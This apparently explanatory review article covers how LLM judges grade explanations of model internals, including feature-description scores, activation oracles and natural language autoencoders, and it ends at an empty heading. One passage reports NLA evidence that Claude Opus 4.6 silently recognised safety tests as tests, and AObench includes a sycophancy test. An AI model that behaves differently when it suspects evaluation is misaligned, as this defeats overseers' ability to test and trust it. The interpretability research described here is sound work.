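# Using LLM judges to grade written explanations of model internals

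## Written explanations of model internals and what it means to grade them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. A large language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and the next layer takes these vectors as its input. Each vector is called an activation. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,560 numbers each. A person can't work out what an activation represents just by reading its numbers.

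Researchers have for some years used language models to describe the content of model activations in words. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of single neurons in the older GPT-2 (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2025). Newer tools describe a whole activation in a paragraph or answer questions about it. The model under study is the target model, the text about its activations is an explanation, and the model that writes the text is the explainer. Explainers make mistakes, so their explanations need grading, and the grader is very often another language model.

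### Three kinds of explanation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions, called SAE features, from a large learned set. The SAE for Gemma 3 4B has 16,384 features, and only a small fraction are active on any one token (fewer than 60 in the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied). Features don't come with descriptions, so Paulo and colleagues showed a language model 40 short passages on which a feature was active and asked what they had in common. The model described one feature as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence." Its description of another begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most of the nouns in English. The pronoun description also scored much higher (0.95 against 0.68) when a second model used each description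 to pick out the passages that activate its feature.

An activation oracle (AO) is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on target models that play the game Taboo, in which each model hints at a secret word without stating it. They extracted activations from the point where the target model begins its reply, passed them to the oracle and asked for the secret word. In one case the oracle correctly answered "tree". Across the Taboo models it found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Nobody had trained the oracle to express doubt, so it tends to answer whether or not it has a good answer.

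A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an activation without being asked a question about it. It consists of two models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. They are trained together to bring the rebuilt activation close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues applied an NLA to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the target model had written any of the second line, the NLA produced several short paragraphs, one of which described a verse "likely about a rabbit character who steals/eats carrots". The second line did end in "rabbit". The same explanation quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere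 in the prompt. Anthropic's shorter announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses that phrase to illustrate hallucination, meaning a specific claim in an explanation that is false or unsupported.

### Why a language model does the grading

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a text, here an explanation. The prompt usually contains a rubric, which sets out the grading criteria and scale.

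The main reason to use an LLM judge is the volume of explanations. An SAE can have millions of features, and Paulo and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret each one by hand. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adds that manual interpretation is subjective as well as slow. NLAs produce text even faster. For one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from every transcript and generated an explanation for each token.

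A few lines of code can check whether an oracle's answer was "tree", but a person or a model has to read the rabbit paragraph to grade it. A good explanation of that activation could mention a rhyme, an animal, a joke about carrots or the word "rabbit" itself, in any order and mixed with other material.

### What a good explanation must be

Four requirements recur in this literature, although most papers test only one or two of them. An explanation should be true, and specific enough that it would not fit many different activations. It should also be informative, since "the last token is a comma" can be true and exact but useless. Finally, its content should come from the activation and not be something a reader could get from the surrounding text alone.

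The demands for truth and specificity can conflict. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, questioned an oracle about a target model that was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle when some of the plates are identical. They asked whether the model was considering alternatives, and the oracle answered "the different arrangements of the letters in the word 'BANANA'." This is specific but false, though it is close, because counting the arrangements of a word with repeated letters is a very similar problem. If the answer had stopped after "the different arrangements", it would have been true, but it would also fit almost any counting problem. Two graders who both read the answers correctly can therefore disagree, since one who cares most about truth will prefer the short version and one who cares most about specificity may well prefer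 the long one.

The requirement that content come from the activation is the hardest to judge from the text alone, because an oracle can answer by text inversion, which means recovering the words near an activation without reading anything further from it. Suppose the target model has just written "modular arithmetic" and is about to revise its answer. An oracle that answers "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic" may have detected something about the model's state, or it may have recovered two nearby words and added a stock phrase. Jakkli and colleagues point out that about 600,000 of the oracle's million or so training examples consisted of predicting words before or after a given position, so it was trained extensively to recover nearby text.

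In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured how much activations helped in answering factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country has. They used a text-only baseline, a model given the same text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and a model fine-tuned to read activations both averaged 64% correct, while an older method without fine-tuning averaged 38%. They then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations and gave that rebuilt text to an ordinary model, which scored 82% on the currency questions, against 79% for the activation reader. A correct answer on these questions is therefore no evidence that the activation reader did anything other than recover the input text and answer from it, though the results don't prove that it worked this way.

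A related problem is that the explainer is a capable language model with its own knowledge. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle work describes a hypothetical target model that represents several facts about a user but has not combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle with access to those facts could draw that conclusion itself. "The user is Irish" would then be a true, specific and informative statement about the user, but a wrong account of what the target model represents.

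### Why there is usually no ground truth

Ground truth is an answer known independently of the explainer and the judge. Someone grading a translation can check it against the original text or ask a second translator. An activation is a list of numbers, and nobody can look up its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that, in general, they lack ground truth for the information in an activation.

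They ran into this when NLA explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests without saying so. They could not observe what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect the belief. For example, they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and mentions of testing in the explanations became rarer or stayed level. This is reasonable indirect evidence. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state that only tracked artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded in the same way. The objection seems right, but the experiments still show that something in the activations follows the difference between tests and ordinary use. They leave open whether "the model believes it is being tested" correctly describes it.

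Researchers can sometimes train a model so that they know the ground truth. For example, they choose the secret word when they train a Taboo model, so they can compare explanations with it. Such cases are valuable but rather unlike the ones people want explanations for, where the difficulty is that no one knows what the model has represented.

### Four jobs for a judge

Grading explanations with an LLM judge can refer to several quite different procedures. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses four of them. Its target model is Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and its usual judge is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

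The simplest task for a judge is to rate quality directly. Bazzani and Mossing had the judge score how vague their NLA's explanations were at successive stages of training. Jakkli and colleagues similarly had a Claude Opus model classify oracle answers, and it labelled 49.4% of them vague or generic. There is no answer key to check such ratings against, so this approach assumes that the judge can recognise a good explanation when it reads one.

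Matching an explanation to a known answer relies less on the judge's taste. For 20 Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing showed the judge an NLA explanation, asked it to guess three words, and counted a success if the secret word was among them. The judge only has to guess, and a program can do the final comparison. This method assumes that the activation contains the known answer, so that a miss is the explainer's error, but that assumption may not hold. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations of activations from the start of the model's reply mention the secret word far more often than explanations from anywhere else, so an evaluator who chose a later token would have given the same NLA a lower score.

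A judge can also use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B sets of 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. Sometimes the model chose the wrong option because of the square, and sometimes it would have chosen it anyway. The researchers told these cases apart by removing the square and asking again. The judge read the NLA's explanation of the activation at the final square, together with 48 labelled examples, and estimated the probability that the square had caused the wrong answer. Scoring a feature description by whether it helps a model predict where the feature is active is a similar method. Grading by prediction assumes that the activation holds information about the behaviour, and that the judge bases its prediction on the explanation and not on its own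 guess about the case. The first assumption is doubtful in this test because scores did not rise as the NLA improved, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under other conditions.

In the remaining job, the judge splits an explanation into separate claims and checks each against the passage that the target model was processing. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, which covered 1,000 documents, the judge sorted claims into those about the text, those about what would come next and those that nobody could check, and the accuracy score counted only claims about the text. This relies on the large assumption that accuracy about the text is a fair guide to accuracy about the activation. An explainer that only copied the passage would get full marks, and the score leaves out claims about the target model's plans or suspicions,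 which are the reason for having an explainer.

The result can depend on which job the explanations are graded on. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports tests on NLAs for three open models. A separate reader model made better predictions from the explanations after training than before, but the explanations also contained more claims that the source text did not support.

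### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same explanation the same grade each time, and valid if its grades measure what they are supposed to measure. A judge that gave every explanation five out of ten would be perfectly reliable but useless, because its grades would not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

Reliability is the easier of the two to examine because it only requires repeating the grading. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) warn that LLM judges are noisy on open-ended outputs and that several of their own measures change with the wording of the prompt. Averaging many grades reduces random noise but doesn't correct a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing.

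Validity gets less attention. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one NLA from ordinary explanations and another from implausible ones. After training, an LLM judge rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as plausible and 0.7% of the second's. This wide gap would probably persist if the claims were graded again. But the experiment did not address whether an LLM's judgments of plausibility are valid, and a claim can sound plausible and still be false.

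Comparing a judge with human graders helps, as long as it is clear what the humans were grading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a judge to decide whether an NLA explanation referred to the target model being tested. The hard part was separating explanations that directly mention a test from those that only describe a test-like format. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. This is good evidence that the judge reads explanations much as a careful person would. But they had no more access than the judge to what the target model represented, so their agreement cannot show that the explanations were accurate.

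## Scoring feature descriptions by how well they predict activations

Descriptions of SAE features are easier to check than descriptions of whole activations, because anyone with the target model and the SAE can run them on new text and record where a feature is active and how strongly. Someone who understood the feature should be able to predict these activations, so researchers usually grade a description by how well a judge can use it to predict them.

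### The standard procedure

Paulo and colleagues run the target model and its SAE over ten million tokens of ordinary text and record each feature's activations. The explainer then writes a description of each feature from passages with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. A judge reads the description and predicts how the feature behaves on other passages, without seeing their activations. A program compares these predictions with the recorded activations. The test passages should be ones the explainer never saw, because a description can fit the examples it was written from and nothing else.

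The description depends a good deal on which passages the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest activations, the descriptions were often concise and specific but missed weaker activations. When they sampled passages evenly across the whole range of activation strengths, the descriptions were sometimes too broad to be useful. A low score can therefore come from a poor choice of examples, even if the feature has a clear meaning.

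### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

Bills and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring for their 2023 neuron descriptions. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and also judged them, by predicting from each one how active the neuron would be at each token of a passage. The score, known as simulation, is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one rises as the other falls. Correlation does not depend on scale, so predictions that are all half the true size can still score 1.

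Simulation suits SAE features less well. Paulo and colleagues point out that a feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, while simulation concentrates on passages where it is active. It is also expensive, since the judge has to produce a number for every token. In work first released in 2024, they proposed treating a description as a classifier that separates passages where the feature is active from passages where it is not. Two of their scores are now common:

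- In detection, the judge reads whole passages and says for each one whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active.

Detection and fuzzing scores reveal different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the" only in legal documents, but its description says only "the word 'the'". The description would score well on fuzzing, because the judge can tell a correctly marked "the" from a wrongly marked noun. It would score badly on detection, because nearly every English passage contains the word. A description that names the right kind of document but the wrong word would score well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

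Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, add a fourth score, purity, which they take from a 2025 evaluation framework by Puri and colleagues. The judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, as 0, 1 or 2, and the evaluator discards the passages rated 1. A program then ranks the rest by the feature's real activation, strongest first, and computes the average precision. For each passage that expresses the concept, it finds the share of passages at that rank or higher that also express it, then averages these shares. If only the first, second and fourth passages express the concept, the purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. Low purity means that the feature is also strongly active on things the description doesn't mention.

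### A worked example from SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of detection. For each of 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini reads a description and 14 shuffled windows of text, each 128 tokens long, and predicts which windows activate the feature. Ten windows are random, two contain the feature's strongest activations, and two are sampled with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.

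The score is the share of windows that the judge gets right. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write it as

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where M is the number of windows, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active in window m and 0 if not, ŷₘ is the judge's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A rare feature is normally inactive in all ten random windows, so a judge that answers "none" every time gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%. The table compares this strategy with others. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active windows that the judge finds and the share of inactive windows that it correctly rejects.

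| Judge's answers | Active windows found (of 4) | False alarms (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None" every time | 0 | 0 | 71% | 50% |
| Finds half, no false alarms | 2 | 0 | 86% | 75% |
| Finds all, with some false alarms | 4 | 4 | 71% | 80% |
| "All" every time | 4 | 10 | 29% | 50% |

A useless description and one that lets the judge find every active passage with four false alarms both get 71% raw accuracy. Raw accuracy also makes weak results look better than they are. A score of 80% is less than a third of the way from the 71% the judge gets by answering "none" to a perfect score. Readers should check how many of the test passages were active, and preferably see the accuracy for active and inactive passages separately.

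Balanced accuracy doesn't solve the problem of vagueness, because random windows make an easy test. Suppose a feature is active on cricket and its description says "sports". If 3% of random windows mention a sport, the judge will wrongly predict activity on about 3% of them, which lowers the description's balanced accuracy by only about two points. A harder test would include passages about football and tennis, where the description predicts activity but the feature is inactive.

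Sampling all the test passages at random would be worse still. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates then appears perfect, because the judge correctly predicts "inactive" for every passage. SAEBench avoids this by including four active windows in every test, but if all four mentioned Socrates, the test would still not reveal that the description omits Los Angeles.

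Zhang and Wang instead show the judge three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ask it to put them in order. They tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the middle and high cases. Ranking scored the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. The test rather favours ranking, because the swap didn't change where each feature was active, which is all that yes-or-no scoring measures. But it does show that detection and fuzzing largely miss errors about activation strength.

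### How much the scores depend on the procedure

If one SAE scores 0.68 and another 0.72, the difference could come from the SAEs or from the way the researchers ran the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much each contributes. They used SAEs for two target models, Pythia-160M, a very small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. All four scores came from the same judge, Google's Gemini Flash. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

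- the corpus, meaning the collection of text that supplies the passages (general web text in two versions, Wikipedia or computer code);
- the random draw of ten examples for the explainer from a feature's 100 strongest, repeated five times;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording of the description, with three paraphrases of each original.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

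ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when only the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. An ICC near 0 means a feature's score from one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features. By the convention van der Ben and colleagues follow, values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are good. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

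| Score | New corpus | New draw | New explainer | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Purity | 0.12 / 0.11 | −0.01 / −0.08 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection are robust to paraphrasing, which suggests that the judge responds to a description's meaning rather than its exact words. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have inflated the result, but paraphrases from GPT-4o-mini gave similar values on Pythia (0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection).

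Fuzzing is unstable even under paraphrase, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. Their fuzzing scores were barely above chance, averaging between 0.51 and 0.57 in the draw and paraphrase tests, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores this close to chance contain little signal for a repeat run to reproduce, so the instability may reflect this setup more than fuzzing in general.

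Some variation between corpora is legitimate, since a feature can have a clear role in code and hardly appear in Wikipedia. The descriptions of one Apertus feature are more worrying. On web text, the explainer described it as "Headings, titles, or introductory sections", on Wikipedia as the attribution of statements or beliefs, and on code as assembly language. These descriptions have almost nothing in common, yet each had a simulation score between 0.68 and 0.82 on the corpus it came from. A good score on one corpus is therefore weak evidence that the description holds on others.

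#### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average detection score was steady across the five draws, but the scores of individual features were not. The mean stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia and at about 0.60 on Apertus, while the ICC was 0.18 and 0.07, respectively. Changes in individual features can cancel out in the mean. If one feature goes from 0.55 to 0.65 and another from 0.65 to 0.55, their average is 0.60 both times, but their ranking has reversed.

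To measure changes in ranking, van der Ben and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring features from each of two runs and computed their Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. They divided this by the overlap expected from picking features at random to get a ratio they call lift. For detection under a new draw, the lift was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. On average, two top-ten lists shared less than one feature under a new draw and about nine under paraphrase.

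This is partly because the detection test is coarse. Each feature is tested on ten active and ten inactive passages with yes-or-no answers, so its score can only change in steps of 0.05, which was also about the standard deviation across features. Many features must therefore have tied, and one changed answer could move a feature far up or down the list. Someone who picks the ten "most interpretable" features from a single run for closer study is choosing mostly by luck. More test passages per feature would probably help.

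In the simulation results, one Pythia feature had almost the same description in all five draws, beginning each time with algebraic or mathematical equations, but its scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages, not the descriptions, and that checking whether descriptions stay similar cannot replace repeating the scoring.

The averages for simulation also varied, from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. An average over more than 200 features should not vary this much between independent random draws. The five averages also had the same order and nearly the same values on Apertus. Something shared by all the features in a draw probably shifted the scores, so part of this instability may come from the experiment rather than from simulation as a method. The published simulation prompt also specifies one number per text,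 whereas the 2023 method needs one per token. The instability doesn't affect the finding for detection, because its averages hardly moved.

#### Comparing SAEs, and what to report

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE designs with everything else held fixed. For detection scores on Apertus, the design accounted for 15% of the variation and the choice of corpus for 46%. In every other case, the design accounted for at most 3%. (The percentages in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its tables, but the conclusion is the same.) Karvonen, Rager and colleagues had already noted that it is often hard to tell SAE designs apart by their automated scores. A small difference between scores in two papers that used different procedures is therefore not evidence that one SAE is better.

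Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check before anyone interprets the scores. The evaluator repeats the whole scoring several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw because it is the easiest to change. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift for the top features is at least 2. Under a new draw, detection on Pythia would barely meet the lift threshold and would miss the ICC threshold. They add that passing is a minimum condition and doesn't show that the scores are valid.

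They also ask that every paper report five things:

- the corpus, with its name, size and subject matter;
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them;
- the number of independent draws;
- the explainer's name and version;
- at least one measure of stability.

The list omits the judge. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the judge fixed, so they didn't measure its effect, but they cite earlier findings by Paulo and colleagues that a smaller judge gives lower detection and fuzzing scores. An evaluator should add the judge's name, version and prompt, along with the proportion of active passages in the test.

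### Scores on untrained models

Even if the scores were stable, it would still be unclear what they measure. A high score is direct evidence that a description predicts where a feature is active, but people often take it to also mean that the SAE has found something the target model learned and uses.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this second reading in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with randomised parameters, for example with every parameter drawn from a bell curve. A fully randomised model has learned nothing about language, yet in many but not all settings its SAE features had description scores similar to the trained model's.

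A likely explanation is that the text itself has structure. Even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "Tuesday", an explainer can describe it, and a judge can perfectly predict when it is active. The description is accurate, but it describes the input rather than anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing results with those from a randomised model.

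*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related result from randomising part of the SAE and leaving the target model intact. SAEs with feature directions or activation patterns fixed to random values scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Because a partly random SAE can score this high, the gap between a trained SAE and such a baseline is more informative than either score alone.

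Scoring by prediction from text can also undervalue a feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the passages that activate it share no simple pattern. The feature is easy to describe by its effect on the model's output, but a test that uses only the input doesn't measure that effect.

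Wang and colleagues studied usefulness more broadly through steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three target models and compared each SAE's SAEBench score with its steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so the two scores ranked a pair of SAEs in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared among the features that steered best. An LLM judge also rated the steering, so both scores contain some judge error. Still, someone who wants features for steering should test steering directly.

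### Scoring features without a description

A low detection score has at least three possible causes. The feature may have no clear meaning, the explainer may have described it badly, or the judge may have misused a good description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the description. Their main test, intruder detection, asks an evaluator to pick the odd one out of five short passages. The feature is active at similar strength in four of them and inactive in the fifth, the intruder, which comes from passages that activate other features. Active tokens are highlighted, and the intruder has random tokens highlighted so that it doesn't stand out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

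The two authors did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. For about one feature in seven, they found the intruder less than 30% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the authors did (a correlation of 0.85), although it usually did slightly worse at the task. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%, so the method needs a capable judge.

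Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that needs less compute because it replaces the LLM with a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector. The method checks whether the active passages lie closer to one another than to inactive ones. It is very fast, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder task. They suspect that the small model represents the passage as a whole and gives too little weight to the token on which the feature is active.

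Among the older scores, fuzzing correlated more strongly with human intruder accuracy (0.69) than detection did (0.50), although fuzzing was the least dependable score in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments. The intruder task highlights tokens just as fuzzing does, which may explain some of fuzzing's advantage. The evidence is limited to 56 features and two human evaluators, but it is a reason not to drop fuzzing on the basis of one study.

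Scoring without a description eliminates variation from the explainer, its prompt and its choice of examples. It is also fairer to features that people can recognise but can't easily put into words. The random choice of passages still causes variation. The problem with untrained models very probably remains too, because the intruder task is easy for a feature that is active on "Tuesday", whether or not the model has learned anything.

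The larger drawback of intruder detection is that it grades the feature and cannot grade an explanation. Checking whether a particular description is right still requires detection, fuzzing or a similar test. The two kinds of test work well together. If evaluators can pick out the intruder but the description scores badly on detection, the problem is probably the description, and it is worth running the explainer again with different examples. If both scores are low, the feature may have no single meaning.

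## Where judges fail on open-ended descriptions of activations

LLM judges often accept explanations of single activations that they should reject. Unlike descriptions of SAE features, these explanations seldom make predictions that a program can check. An explanation may be one sentence about the target model's uncertainty or several paragraphs about topic, tone and the next word.

### Vague answers and invented ones

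*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes how Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested published activation oracles on tasks relevant to safety. In most of their experiments, the target model was Qwen3 32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the activations came from the middle of its 64 layers. They questioned the oracle 77 times about 33 pieces of this reasoning, on problems in geometry, combinatorics, physics, logic and number theory. A Claude Opus judge labelled 38 of the 77 answers (49.4%) vague or generic. Even if every label were right, the small sample would make this figure uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so it is only precise enough to support "about half".

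The oracle's answers remained vague even when the type or wording of the question changed. In one case the target model was counting the layers of a nested expression that began 3(1+3(…)). In another it was working through what A, B and C had said in a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers. The answers seemed to capture the gist of such problems but were too general to show what the target model was unsure about.

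Some of the invented answers were near misses, like the one about arranging the letters of "BANANA", but others were far off. One of these was for a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after someone adds a few every minute (none, because they melt). The target model had just settled on 20 and was about to reconsider whether the frying took three minutes or four. Bauer and colleagues later built a test for errors about subject matter, giving the example of confusing ice cubes with hen houses.

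*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the study, reports that the oracles are often too vague to be falsifiable and that they confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific. An evaluator who measures only vagueness or only hallucination can therefore record an improvement when the oracle has exchanged one fault for the other.

### Correct answers that may come from nearby text

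A correct answer can also mislead if the oracle inferred it from the text around the activation. To find out how often this happens, Jakkli and colleagues had Qwen3 32B solve arithmetic problems 2,000 times and used an LLM judge to flag the points where it backtracked. They selected about 2,300 points where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. In one case, the oracle received activations only for the text "-4006." and had to work out why the model was about to backtrack.

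They scored each answer for correctness, specificity and how easily someone could guess it from the text of the chosen tokens. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. They then removed every case that a language model could answer correctly from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 answers.

The filter is strict and may undercount good answers, because the oracle may really have read the activation in some of the cases it removes. Grading errors probably raise the count, and the effect can be large when good answers are rare. If only 5% of the answers were good, a judge that passed all of them and 5% of the bad ones would be right about 95% of the time, but it would report that almost 10% were good.

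The oracle did beat two text-only baselines. A language model that saw only the text of the chosen tokens got none of 181 questions right, and one that also saw the user's prompt got 51. But a follow-up experiment suggests that much of the oracle's success came from repeating keywords that appeared just before those tokens. The researchers took cases that the oracle had answered correctly and edited an earlier step, so that the target model would backtrack at the same words for a different reason. In one case, the model had confirmed that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed from identities to digits, but the words "units digit" came immediately before the tokens it was reading. Across 15 edited solutions, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the tokens.

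Another test kept the oracle from relying on the text. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a fact needed for the answer. A complete problem might give a swimming pool's length and width, and its partner only the floor area. They then collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred naturally in the target model's responses to both kinds of problem. The tokens were identical, but the model's state should have differed. The oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

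The oracle also reported missing information for 59% of the fragments from complete problems. Because its answers hardly changed, it must have done so for about the same share of fragments from incomplete problems. An evaluator who tested only incomplete problems would have concluded that the oracle detects missing information more than half the time. A judge grading those answers one by one could not have noticed the mistake, since each "yes" was correct.

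Some of the other tests needed no judge. When the oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before the target model wrote it, it kept producing 10 and 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369. It did better at choosing the reason for a change of course from four options (66% correct against 47% for a text-only baseline), though there were only 15 questions, so the gap is three answers. The clearest success came from a test that steered the target model towards talking like a pirate. At low strength, the output was nearly identical to normal text, and a language model that read it did not detect the change, but the oracle did. That result is hard to explain by the oracle recovering nearby words.

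### Which AObench scores depend on a judge

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix vagueness and hallucination, and built AObench, a benchmark of eleven tests, to measure whether they had succeeded. The table groups the tests by what decides the score, since a test with a known answer depends much less on a judge's opinion.

| Test | What the oracle has to do | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Name the target model's secret word | The word |
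| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the system prompt | The prompt |
| MMLU Prediction | Predict the exam answer the target model would give if interrupted | The answer it gives |
| Number Prediction | Name the numbers in an equation | The numbers |
| Sycophancy | Detect that the target model is bending to the user | How the researchers built the case |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the target model is about to change course | What it does next |
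| Missing Information | Notice a gap in the question | The known gap, matched to free text |
| Domain Confusion | Avoid naming a completely wrong subject | The passage, matched to free text |
| Activation Sensitivity | Answer differently when the same tokens come from different contexts | A comparison of two answers |
| Hallucination | Avoid unsupported details | A reading of the answer against its context |
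| Vagueness | Be concrete, specific and falsifiable | An opinion of the answer |

Activation Sensitivity generalises the test with identical fragments. The judge's task is relatively easy because it only has to decide whether two answers differ in meaning. It does not have to decide whether either is true, and both can be wrong even when they differ.

The improved oracle raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted so that guessing scores zero. Most of the tests showed gains, so the evidence for the new oracle doesn't depend on a judge's opinion alone. The hallucination score, where higher means fewer hallucinations, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. This score is based largely on known answers because it averages the Hallucination test with Missing Information, Number Prediction and Domain Confusion.

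The vagueness score has no comparable support. It rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where guessing would again score zero, so the relative gain is large but the score is still low. The score is also central to the paper's main claim. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and those in ease of use substantial, and they describe the new oracle as substantially less vague. In the abstract of the conference version, they more cautiously call the gains on hallucination and vagueness "modest but significant".

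They have doubts about this judge. They warn that judging vagueness reliably takes careful prompt design and manual spot checks, and that language models are not very good at telling good oracle responses from bad ones. They have also said that Claude is poor at this judgment and that the vagueness score may not be very useful. When they tried to train an oracle on a judge's preferences, they struggled to get correct labels even with an explicit rubric. The oracle may still have become more specific, and their own reading of its answers agrees with the score. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, so a small difference in this score is not a reliable basis for choosing between two oracles.

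Vagueness and hallucination also interact in the results. Hallucination at first got worse when the researchers introduced better conversational training data. They attribute this to the oracle making more specific claims, which gave the judge more to mark as wrong. The earlier oracle may have looked more truthful because its answers were vaguer.

### Grading NLA explanations claim by claim

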